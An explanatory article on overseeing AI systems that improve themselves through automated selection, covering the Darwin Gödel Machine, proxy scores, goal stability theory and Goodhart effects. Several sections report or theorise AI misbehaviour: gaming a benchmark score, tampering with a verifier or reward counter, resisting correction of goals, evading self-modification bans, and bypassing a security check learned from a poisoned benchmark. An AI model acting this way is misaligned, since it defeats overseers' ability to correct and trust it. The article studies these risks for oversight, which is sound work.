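# Overseeing AI systems that improve themselves by automated selection

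## What a self-improvement loop is and what it can change

A self-improvement loop is a repeated cycle in which an AI system proposes changes to itself, an automated test scores them, and the accepted changes shape the next cycle. A loop may change the system's code, written instructions, tests or training. Most current loops work on agents, which are programs that wrap a large language model in code so that it can run commands, edit files and work through many steps without human help. People choose the test and set the budget, but nobody has to approve each change once the loop is running.

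The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often drop this condition, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes it.

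The loops that exist are much narrower. The simplest kind compares a changed version of the system, the candidate, with the version in use, the incumbent, and replaces the incumbent only if the candidate scores higher. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran such a loop, called AIDE², for eight days on an agent that does machine-learning research. It produced 99 rewrites of the agent's code, seven of which beat the incumbent at the time. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that human engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs of the same protocol accepted only two and four rewrites, so the number accepted varies a good deal from run to run.

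### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is more elaborate, and several later systems build on it. It started from a single coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them whole. The agent made requested changes to software repositories. Its own source code is also a repository, so the researchers could have it modify itself.

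A cycle begins with the choice of a parent. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions instead of a single incumbent, and draws the parent from it at random, with unequal odds. A version that solves a fraction α of its test tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scorers and the second favours versions with few descendants. A version that solves half its tasks and has no children has weight 0.5. One that solves a fifth of them has weight 0.047, about a tenth as much. But once the stronger version has nine working children its weight is down to 0.05, and the two are nearly level.

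In the next step, diagnosis, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, then describes one improvement as a task for a programmer. o1 is instructed to propose a general improvement, not a fix for a particular repository. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source Python projects, o1's prompt also includes the private tests, which the agent never sees. Some information about the test therefore reaches the model that proposes the changes.

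The parent then does the job on its own code, and the edited copy is the candidate. Each cycle changes only the code around the language model and leaves the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, as they were. One edit let the agent view a file by lines and replace single strings. Another had it make several attempts at a task and use a second model to pick the best.

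Candidates are scored in stages because full tests are expensive. Each candidate first attempts 10 tasks, which mainly check whether it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, candidates that pass this check attempt 50 more. A candidate that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two then attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

At the last step, keep or discard, the archive admits every candidate that compiles and can still edit a codebase, whatever its score. (Only about half of the SWE-bench candidates met this condition.) The score is used afterwards, in the formula for choosing parents. A change that made the agent worse can therefore stay in the archive and acquire descendants, and the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two dips in score. Zhang and colleagues count this as a strength, since it lets the search get past dead ends. The drawback for overseers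 is that a low score does not remove a bad change, so it is important to keep a full record of the lineage, the chain of versions from the original system to the present one with the change made at each step.

The agent cannot edit the rules for the archive or for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues left such edits for future work. They ran everything in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with a time limit on each execution.

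After 80 cycles the best version solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the figures were 30.7% and 14.2%. These are results from 2025, on models that newer ones have long since overtaken, and their interest now lies in what they reveal about the loop. Zhang and colleagues also ran the loop with parts removed, scoring each variant on the subsets of tasks that the loop used for selection:

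| Variant of the loop | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any cycle | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full loop | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest working version only | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent made every edit, so that improvements never fed back into the editing, the loop still achieved 19 points of the full loop's 30-point gain on SWE-bench. Most of the gain therefore came from testing changes and recording the results, and recursion added the rest. The exact split is uncertain because a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the repeat runs that Zhang and colleagues report are for the full loop on Polyglot (three runs, averaging 40.7%). But *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) similarly credits much of the progress of self-modifying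 agents in general to better engineering.

The evidence is mixed on whether the loop produced a better coding agent or only a better score. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. When both agents ran on a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original 19.0%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini kept little of its advantage when the model changed. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 33.3% and the original 32.0%; with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 36.8% and 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues read these figures too as a sign that the improvements generalise across models. But a gain of about one point, compared with more than sixteen with o3-mini, seems to fit better with the view that most of those edits made up for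 o3-mini's particular weaknesses.

### The score and what it stands for

The verifier is whatever decides whether a candidate counts as better. It may be a proof checker, a test suite or another model acting as judge, and it has sometimes been a person. EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could modify its own rules of thumb, but it depended heavily on its user to interpret the output and prune the unproductive rules, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Today's loops automate that job, which accounts for much of their speed.

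A call centre has the same parts. The manager wants staff to solve callers' problems without promising refunds the firm does not owe. This is the intended objective, which combines what the people responsible want to improve with the limits they place on how to improve it. Nobody can measure it directly on every call, so the phone system logs the length of each call and ranks staff by their averages. The phone system is the verifier, and the average call length is the proxy score, the number that stands in for the intended objective.

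Suppose a clerk discovers that transferring a difficult caller marks the call as finished in the log, and colleagues copy the trick. The averages fall, which counts as an improvement, and no alarm goes off, but the team is now getting better at transferring callers. This is a silent change, meaning a shift in what the loop rewards or optimizes for that raises no error and does not lower the proxy score.

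A silent change can also start in the measurement. If a software update makes the phone system count voicemails as calls, the averages fall even though the clerks are working as before. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same problem in AI systems that can revise their own evaluation criteria. A higher score may then reflect a change in what the system measures rather than a gain in performance.

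In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the intended objective is an agent that is better at programming, and so better at reprogramming itself. The proxy score is the share of benchmark tasks it solves, and the verifier is the benchmark's tests. Zhang and colleagues say openly that they are assuming the score reflects the objective. They also warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety and robustness, the loop could amplify the resulting misalignment over successive generations, and their own system did game its score in one experiment. The problem is harder to correct in a loop than in the call centre, where the manager can retrain the staff, because the loop builds each new change on the ones it has already accepted.

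### Three layers that can change

An overseer also needs to know which part of the system a change touches, because the effects appear at different times. Pu and colleagues divide a self-improving system by function. The policy, h, does the tasks; it is the model together with its prompts, memory and tools. The inductive bias, B, is the set of choices that govern how the policy learns, such as which examples to train on. The updater, U, produces and selects future changes to those choices, and may itself be open to change. One full cycle, from time t to t+1, then looks like this:

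hₜ₊₁ = A(hₜ, Eₜ₊₁), where A is the learning process under the current Bₜ

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

E is new experience, and F is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. The first line describes ordinary learning, in which the current rules turn experience into a new policy. In the second line, the current updater produces new learning rules and its own successor. Pu and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that do this and then use the new updater in later cycles.

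A coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches illustrates the layers. In one variant, the agent gains a standing instruction to run the tests before it submits. This changes its behavior on the next task but leaves its training and its updater unchanged.

In another variant, the same fault leads to a new rule for picking training examples that adds more corrected cases of missed tests. The system's behaviour doesn't change until after the next round of training.

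The recursive variant changes the procedure that writes such rules. It replaces a procedure that made a single adjustment based on failure counts with one that searches over several candidate rules. The agent's behaviour and its next training run may look the same at first, because the change takes effect only through the rules the new procedure later writes.

Checking a new selection rule is slower and more expensive than checking a new instruction, and checking a new updater is slower and more expensive still. Pu and colleagues require the instruction to pass a set of held-out coding tasks, which played no part in producing it. The selection rule needs a trial training run. The new updater needs whole trial cycles of improvement, under the same outside criteria and the same total budget as the old one. Someone who watches only the agent's current behavior will probably catch a bad instruction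 but will very likely miss a bad updater.

These layers are roles, and one piece of code can fill several. They don't correspond to the more familiar division between a model's weights and the scaffold around them (prompts, memory, tools and control code). Ren and colleagues note that scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse. A reviewer can also read them line by line, which nobody can do with a change to billions of weights.

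Running systems have changed all three layers, but some far more often than others. Nearly all change how the system does its tasks. AIDE² rewrote its research agent's search policy and memory, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes many methods that retrain a model's weights on its own filtered output. Fewer systems change how the system learns. Promptbreeder evolves prompts and also the instructions for mutating them, and Pu and colleagues class the latter as a change to B under a fixed updater.

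The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify because it improves only part of the process that produces changes. The improved agent makes the next edit, but the diagnosis step and the method for choosing parents stay fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the updater itself editable but did not change the underlying models, the evaluation protocol or (in the main experiments) the method for choosing parents. The verifier is usually the last component that designers open to change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* identifies one exception, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes its evaluators along with its agents.

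Changing an updater does not necessarily improve it. Liu and colleagues stress that a series of stronger agents does not show that the mechanism producing them improved, and there have been few direct comparisons so far. Srikanth and colleagues put one of their evolved agents in charge of the AIDE² loop and compared it with the original improver over three runs each. The two ended at about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was better. Another system, MetaRSI-v1, gained 7.2 points in its second term with a revised updater and 4.9 without the revision, though gains shrank over time in both cases.

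### Selecting among changes and reasoning about one

Self-improving systems vary more in what they change than in how they decide which changes to accept. According to *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), recent systems accept a change either when the model itself judges it useful or when a single overall score rises. These two methods raise different concerns for an overseer.

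When a score decides which changes are kept, no part of the system has to understand why a change works. The psychologist Donald Campbell called this pattern blind variation and selective retention, and proposed it as a general account of discovery. It can produce large improvements with very little insight. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) cites an experiment in which automatic prompt optimisation did about as well with deliberately wrong labels as with correct ones; the experimenters attributed the gains to generic instructions and to selection on validated results. The concern is the verifier, because any change that raises the score survives, including changes that the people responsible would have refused. This can happen without bad intent anywhere in the system.

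The other route goes back to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. This program rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful by its current measure. Zhang and colleagues used benchmark tests instead, because nobody can supply such a proof for practical systems. Even an extra tool may help or hurt a coding agent, depending on the model it uses. The "Darwin" in the name refers to the archive and the selection.

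The Gödel Agent of 2024 stayed closer to the single reasoner. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it as one agent that inspects its own running code, checks its performance, patches the code and then calls itself again, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine has a population of versions. Despite the performance check, the Gödel Agent depends heavily on its own judgment about what to change. The concern therefore shifts to whether its argument for a rewrite is sound and whether the rewritten version will keep pursuing the same goals. A better benchmark helps somewhat with the first problem but hardly at all with the second.

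Most real loops combine reasoned proposals with selection by score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 gives reasons for every proposal, but those reasons have no effect once the candidate has been scored. This protects against the proposer's aims only if the proposer doesn't know, or doesn't use, much about how the verifier works. A model that understood the verifier well could design candidates to score well, and whoever ran the loop would then have to worry about both the test and the model's aims.

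## Whether a system that rewrites itself keeps its goals

A system's goals may change when it rewrites itself. Researchers studied this problem in theory long before anyone ran today's self-improvement loops. They usually imagined an agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and assumed that the agent picks the actions with the highest expected total. Such an agent keeps its goals, in a precise sense, if its later versions still choose the actions that score best under the original function. Whether they do depends mostly on who decides whether to make a rewrite, and on what grounds.

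### Rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine follows the strictest rule. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. One part deals with the environment and the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own initial code and the utility function u, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher writes a possible rewrite and tries to prove a statement of this form:

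u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

Once it has a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality covers continuing to search, which keeps open the chance of finding every better rewrite, so a proof of the inequality also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. The left-hand side covers everything the new code will do, including its own later rewrites. Schmidhuber therefore argues that a proof for one change already covers the changes that follow from it. The machine can even change u, but only if it proves that the new function is better by the standard of the old one.

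The machine thus preserves the utility function it was given, including any mistakes in it. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the highest reward comes from repeating a single pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because running it takes time. The proof justifying the deletion would be correct, and the machine would have improved as measured by its utility function. That function corresponds to the proxy score in a self-improvement loop. The rule protects the score, but whoever wrote the axioms has to make it match the intended objective.

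The guarantee also holds only if the axioms are consistent and true of the real hardware and surroundings. Schmidhuber accepts that physical hardware makes errors, and suggests a version whose theorems hold only with some probability. A Gödel machine must also ignore every improvement it cannot prove, which is a more practical problem and the reason the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed rule that replaces ">" with "≥", so that the machine accepts any rewrite that provably makes things no worse. Under that rule, rewrites can freely change any feature that u leaves out.

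A more modest version of the idea may have better prospects. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs attach a proof to each modification, and argues that progress in verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. Such a proof can establish a formally stated property, for example that the program never writes outside its own folder. Most intended objectives are much harder to state formally.

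### Why an agent with foresight would protect its goals

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, reached a similar conclusion without any proof rule. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) considers a system that pursues some goal, can predict the effects of its actions and can change its own software. If a change gives the system a different goal, its future versions will work towards that goal instead, which is a bad outcome by its present goal. The system therefore avoids such changes and guards against other people making them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

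He doubts that a ban on self-modification would hold. A capable system would try to get around the ban, and could, for instance, build a separate program to do what it cannot do itself.

Omohundro allows some exceptions. A system might delete part of its utility function to save storage, or adopt a preference for revenge because a credible threat deters opponents. It might also accept a changed goal if it expects to be shut down otherwise. He regards most of these cases as rare. The last seems less unusual for AI systems in development, since developers routinely retrain or replace versions they don't like.

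The premise most open to doubt is that real systems behave like maximisers of a single utility function. Omohundro defends it by arguing that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever and gain nothing. Competitors exploit such weaknesses, so a system that inspects its own design has reason to remove them before that happens. This is a good argument that capable systems will tend to become more consistent, but a weaker one about today's systems, which may have no single goal to protect. A system also has to recognise which changes would affect its goal, and Omohundro expects the goals of early systems to be buried in complicated code.

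### Three ways of valuing a future self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into a mathematical model and found that it holds for only one kind of agent. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world, and along with it the policy or the utility function it will have at the next step. (A policy is a rule that selects an action given everything the agent has observed so far.) The model lets the agent make any modification at any time. The agent values an action by

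Q = expected value of (u + γV)

where u is the utility of the next step, V is the value of everything after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The agents differ in which utility function they put into this formula, and in whose behaviour they expect to follow.

Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

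A "hedonistic" agent values the future by the goals it will have then. If it replaces its goals with ones that rate every future as perfect, the total value is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that making this replacement at every step is an optimal policy for such an agent. Afterwards it has no reason to play good chess, and in the worst case its only aim is to survive so that it keeps receiving meaningless rewards.

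An "ignorant" agent uses its present goals but predicts the future as if its present policy would always choose its actions. Replacing that policy therefore makes no difference to its calculation, so it has no reason to seek or avoid the change and may wreck itself by accident.

A "realistic" agent also uses its present goals, but it predicts what the modified version would actually do. If a change would make its successor content to lose at chess, the agent foresees this and rejects the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose equally well by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. If the current version acts optimally, a successor that would choose badly after some possible observation has a strictly lower expected value than the present policy, so the agent does not select it. Any successor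 it does select therefore also acts optimally, and the same argument applies to the next choice. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as making its code run faster, and designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function.

This is the best theoretical case for stable goals, but it also means that if the designers got the original utility function wrong, the realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they wanted it to learn its goals gradually, it will prefer to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning. The realistic agent lacks what researchers call "corrigibility", or openness to correction, for the same reason that its goals are stable.

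A stable goal also does not prevent cheating. Everitt and colleagues note that their result does not rule out the agent altering the chess program so that it gives rewards for games the agent has not won. Omohundro describes a similar case, in which a robot's goal is to maximize its internal counter of wins. The robot can serve that goal perfectly by adding to the counter without ever playing a game. In a self-improvement loop, the equivalent would be an agent that consistently pursues a high score and tampers with the verifier to get it.

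### Small errors that grow

The proof for the realistic agent assumes that it always finds the best action, which no real system does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed this assumption. They consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by up to ε in expected discounted value. If it cannot modify itself, the shortfall never exceeds ε. If it can, the expected shortfall at step t can be as large as

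min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

The growth comes from discounting. Measured from the start, a loss of size δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ. An agent that tolerates errors of ε measured from the start therefore tolerates a successor at step t that loses up to ε/γ^(t−1), measured at that step. If γ = 0.9, the most an agent can ever gain is 10, so ε = 0.1 is an error of 1%. The possible loss is then 0.29 at step 11, 0.82 at step 21, and the full 10 by step 45. With γ = 0.99 and the same relative error, the possible loss reaches its maximum after about 460 steps.

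Tětek and colleagues also examined agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, model of the world or discount rate, and found that their losses do not grow with time. If the utility function is off by at most ε at each step, the loss stays within 2ε/(1 − γ) however long the agent runs. This is because such an agent never picks a successor it judges to be worse, and its judgements are nearly right. In this model, choosing rewrites imperfectly does more damage in the long run than a small error in the goal.

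The figures describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that typical agents deteriorate this badly. Their model also gives the agent unlimited power to change itself and includes no human who could correct it. An overseer can limit the changes and make corrections. But a loop that accepts each candidate on its next score alone looks like an unfavourable case, because it ignores what the candidate will go on to accept, and in the model heavier discounting of the future speeds up the decline.

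### Why a successor is hard to trust

An agent that wants to keep its goals has to judge its successor before handing over control. If the successor is more capable, the agent cannot do this by predicting everything the successor will do. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers could not predict its moves against Garry Kasparov but could be confident that it was trying to win, because they understood how it searched for moves. Reasoning this way about a system one cannot predict is called Vingean reflection. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a technical report on it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents reliable reasoning by an agent about its future versions as one part of keeping an intelligence explosion aligned with human interests.

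Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that this kind of trust runs into a problem in logic. The argument goes as follows:

1. An agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms.
3. It cannot list the successor's future actions, so it cannot check them one by one. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.
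4. Since the two share their axioms, this guarantee amounts to "whatever I can prove is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, a consistent logical system with enough arithmetic can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. A system that could prove this for every X would also prove every falsehood.
6. The agent therefore cannot approve a successor with its own powers of proof in this way.

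A system that rewrites itself can approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. But that successor can only approve one with still weaker axioms, and after enough generations the axioms are too weak to prove much.

Trusting the successor without a reason doesn't work either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) links this option to the procrastination paradox, in which an agent must press a button but can choose the day. Each day it puts off pressing the button because it expects tomorrow's version to do it. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button.

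The obstacle affects the Gödel machine too. To prove that a new proof searcher is an improvement, the machine has to show something about proofs the new searcher has not found yet. Schmidhuber expects most changes to the searcher to be limited ones, such as a faster subroutine, and these seem to avoid much of the difficulty.

Probabilistic reasoning may offer a way around Löb's theorem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the theorem does not hold for such reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain agents which maximise expected utility never strictly prefer to modify themselves. One of these agents chooses its entire policy in a single calculation, so no decision has to rely on a later one. Demski and colleagues do not find this result very satisfying. Another agent decides case by case, which is closer to the real problem,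 but the proof assumes outright that its separate decisions fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Even if the proofs hold, these agents may still modify themselves in ways they are indifferent to.

An AI system might be reluctant to improve itself at all because it would be hard to trust its successor. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this depends on the order in which three abilities emerge: improving itself, recognising the risk from misaligned AI, and aligning an improved version. A system with the first two but not the third would have good reason to hold back. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely than the dangerous ones, and that AI systems could also resist self-improvement collectively. This offers limited reassurance to someone running an automated loop, where the model is told to propose improvements and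 a test determines what happens to them.

### When only the score decides

So far, the agent whose goals are at stake has approved the change itself. In a loop that selects by score, the verifier decides instead, and the incumbent's goals affect the outcome only through what it proposes. Even an incumbent that met every condition of the realistic agent could not reject a high-scoring successor with different goals.

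The argument from selection rests on only three premises: versions differ, descendants inherit the differences, and the score affects which versions have descendants. Traits that raise the score will then tend to spread, whatever else they do, and traits that lower it will tend to disappear. For instance, an agent that habitually asks permission before deleting files might lose time on every test. A trait with no effect on the score can vanish by chance. Only the filter that selects versions protects the traits people want to keep. Selecting harder on a flawed score can also widen the gap between the score and what people wanted.

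Omohundro argues that evolution and economic competition put pressure only on weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, while a system that examines its own design can deal with weaknesses nobody has exploited yet. A verifier is like evolution because it penalises only the faults its tests trigger. If the tests are corrupt, it may reward a fault. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system learned from a poisoned benchmark to bypass a security check, and its descendants kept bypassing it after further cycles on a clean benchmark.

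One advantage of selection over foresight is that whoever controls the verifier can correct the loop by changing the test, without the incumbent's cooperation. A realistic agent with the wrong goal would resist such a correction. This advantage lasts only while the system cannot influence the verifier.

Dan Hendrycks applied the argument to whole economies in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Competing companies and militaries copy the AI systems that serve them well and drop the others. He expects this process to favour systems that deceive people and gain power, even if nobody sets out to build them. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that the process is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild, because people with foresight choose which systems to keep and can choose docile ones, as breeders did with dogs. Boudry and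 Friederich agree that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

An automated loop lies between these two cases. People decide what to select for, as a breeder does, but they don't look at every generation. A breeder who let an automatic scale choose the puppies would get heavier dogs and only learn about their temperament later. The domestication reply is reassuring only if the test measures the traits people care about, and a benchmark of programming tasks does not measure docility. Hendrycks's conclusion doesn't directly apply to a single loop either. Selfish behaviour spreads there only if it raises the score, and it may have few chances to do so with a fixed test in a well-sealed sandbox.

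### How far the theory reaches

These arguments all assume that someone can state the goal in terms that will still make sense after many rounds of change. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that people understand the likely outcomes well enough to do that. At an October 2026 event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, his working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

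Conitzer's explanation is that the participants were imagining different futures. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI that still works mainly through computers. Others pictured AI that acts in the physical world by itself, running factories and building new ones, but reasons in ways people can follow. In the most extreme scenario, the AI thinks in concepts people cannot grasp. Asking people for guidance would then be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. It is hard to say what keeping the same goal would mean for such a system, because people could neither restate the goal in the system's terms nor check it.

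He is also sceptical of leaving the problem to AI systems that do alignment research. If people automated that research completely, the last alignment work they did themselves would be building the system that does it, and they would have to build it without knowing which scenario to prepare for. Disagreements within one working group are weak evidence about a whole field. He is also concerned with self-improvement that takes off, whereas a loop that tunes an agent's code against a benchmark is much easier to analyse. Still, he is right that few people have argued carefully for one of these scenarios over the others.

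Another objection is that idealised agents have little in common with language models in a loop. Nobody can read a utility function off a language model, and often no single agent makes the improvements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through a system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing hardware without any one program rewriting itself. In that case, it is unclear whose goals the theorems would describe.

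Experiments also suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the model. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports on models that were told to improve their own system prompt, the standing instructions they work under, and could decide what counted as an improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped in every run, typically within three rounds, on the grounds that further changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". GPT-4o almost never stopped, and in one run it continued for 101 rounds, adding material such as frameworks for de-escalating crises. Both are older models, but a general theory of rational agents would not have predicted this difference, which probably comes from how their developers trained them.

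A MIRI researcher answered a version of this objection in comments hosted by Open Philanthropy, a funder that had reviewed the institute's work, writing that the systems in question need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. This fairly defends using logic to study the problem, but the theorems still don't predict what real systems will do. They are more useful as a source of conditions to check. For example, the guarantee for the realistic agent holds only if the agent foresees how a change will affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its present goals, and nobody has shown that a language model in a loop does either reliably.

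## Why selecting on an imperfect score goes wrong

When a loop keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates, the winner is usually worse than its score suggests, even if the test is fair on average and nothing in the loop exploits it. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value and therefore overpays. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in systems that generate many answers and keep the one with the best score.

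### How much of the winning score is real

The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Write each candidate's score as

S = V + E

where V is the candidate's true value, measured by the intended objective, and E is the error of the test. Suppose that V and E follow normal (bell-shaped) curves centred on zero, with spreads σV and σE, and that they are independent, so knowing one tells nothing about the other. The scores then have a spread of √(σV² + σE²).

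Let mₙ be the average size of the largest of n draws from a normal curve with spread 1. For 100 draws it is about 2.51. The winner's score is then, on average,

mₙ × √(σV² + σE²)

Only part of this is real. True differences between candidates account for a fraction σV² / (σV² + σE²) of the variation in scores. With normal curves, the same fraction of any given score is, on average, true value. Multiplying the two expressions gives the winner's true value:

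mₙ × σV² / √(σV² + σE²)

More error makes the winning score larger and the winner's true value smaller. With 100 candidates and σV = 1, the figures are:

| Spread of the error | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 20% |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 10% |

With a worse test, a loop's measured gains are therefore larger even though its real gains are smaller. An operator who replaced a slow, careful test with a quick, noisy one could easily mistake the higher scores for faster progress.

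Luck alone can produce a large gain in score. If 100 equally good candidates each have an even chance of solving any of 60 tasks, the top scorer will get about 66%, sixteen points above the average. Real benchmarks are less noisy than this, because most candidates reliably solve the easy tasks and fail the hardest ones.

Testing more candidates does no harm in this model. When true value and error have equal spreads, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the winner's score from 2.2 to 4.6 and its true value from 1.1 to 2.3, so the true value and the amount by which the score overstates it both roughly double. The model treats candidates as independent draws, although each candidate in a real loop descends from earlier ones, but this matters less than the model's assumptions about the error.

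### When a few errors are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when the errors don't follow a normal curve. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In one of the paper's models, a selector accepts only candidates whose score V + E is at least t, and then raises t without limit.

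The outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. With light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, this happens very fast, and the average true value of the accepted candidates rises without limit as selection gets stricter. With heavy-tailed errors, whose frequency falls more slowly than any exponential curve, the average true value eventually returns to that of candidates picked at random, even though the accepted candidates have extremely high scores.

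The most likely explanation for a very high score depends on how rare large errors are. If they are extremely rare, the candidate probably had some real merit as well as some luck. But if they are only fairly rare, by far the most likely explanation is a single huge error, which is no evidence of merit.

Suppose the true value V follows a normal curve with spread 1, and the chance of an error above x shrinks in proportion to 1/x³. For a high threshold t, the accepted candidates then have an average true value of about 3/t, which is 0.3 when t is 10 and 0.03 when t is 100. If the errors were also normal with spread 1, the averages would be about 5 and 50.

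The heavy-tailed result assumes that error and true value are independent, that true value has a finite average, and that very high true values are sufficiently rarer than very large errors. The reassuring result for light tails needs independence too, and a true value with no upper limit. Real tests probably violate independence, and Kwa and colleagues show how much depends on it. Suppose a test is exact for very good and very bad candidates but noisy, with a spread of 2, for middling ones whose true value lies between −1 and 1. The test is right on average at every level of quality, and none of its errors is heavy-tailed. At a high threshold, though, almost everything that gets through is a middling candidate with a lucky score, so the average true value stays below 1 however high the threshold goes. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but candidates near the top of the middling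 range need the least luck, so the average approaches 1.)

Whether real verifiers have heavy-tailed errors is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models (models trained to grade text) and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, but sampling can easily miss rare extremes. A benchmark score that reports the share of tasks solved can't exceed 100%, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, though a worthless candidate with a perfect score would do similar damage. A measure such as "times faster than before" has no upper limit, so it is more vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors.

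### True value that rises and then falls

Experiments on this problem began well before the current loops. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained proxy models to imitate it from examples. As they selected harder on a proxy's score, the gold score first rose and then fell, an effect researchers call over-optimisation. It is worse than the winner's curse in the normal case, where further selection still brings some real gain.

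Khalaf and colleagues later proved that when a system keeps the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, the expected true value can follow only four patterns as n grows: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They call reward hacking "inevitable" for such methods, which seems too strong, because their theorem allows steady improvement. The outcome depends on how true value varies with the proxy score, especially among the highest-scoring answers.

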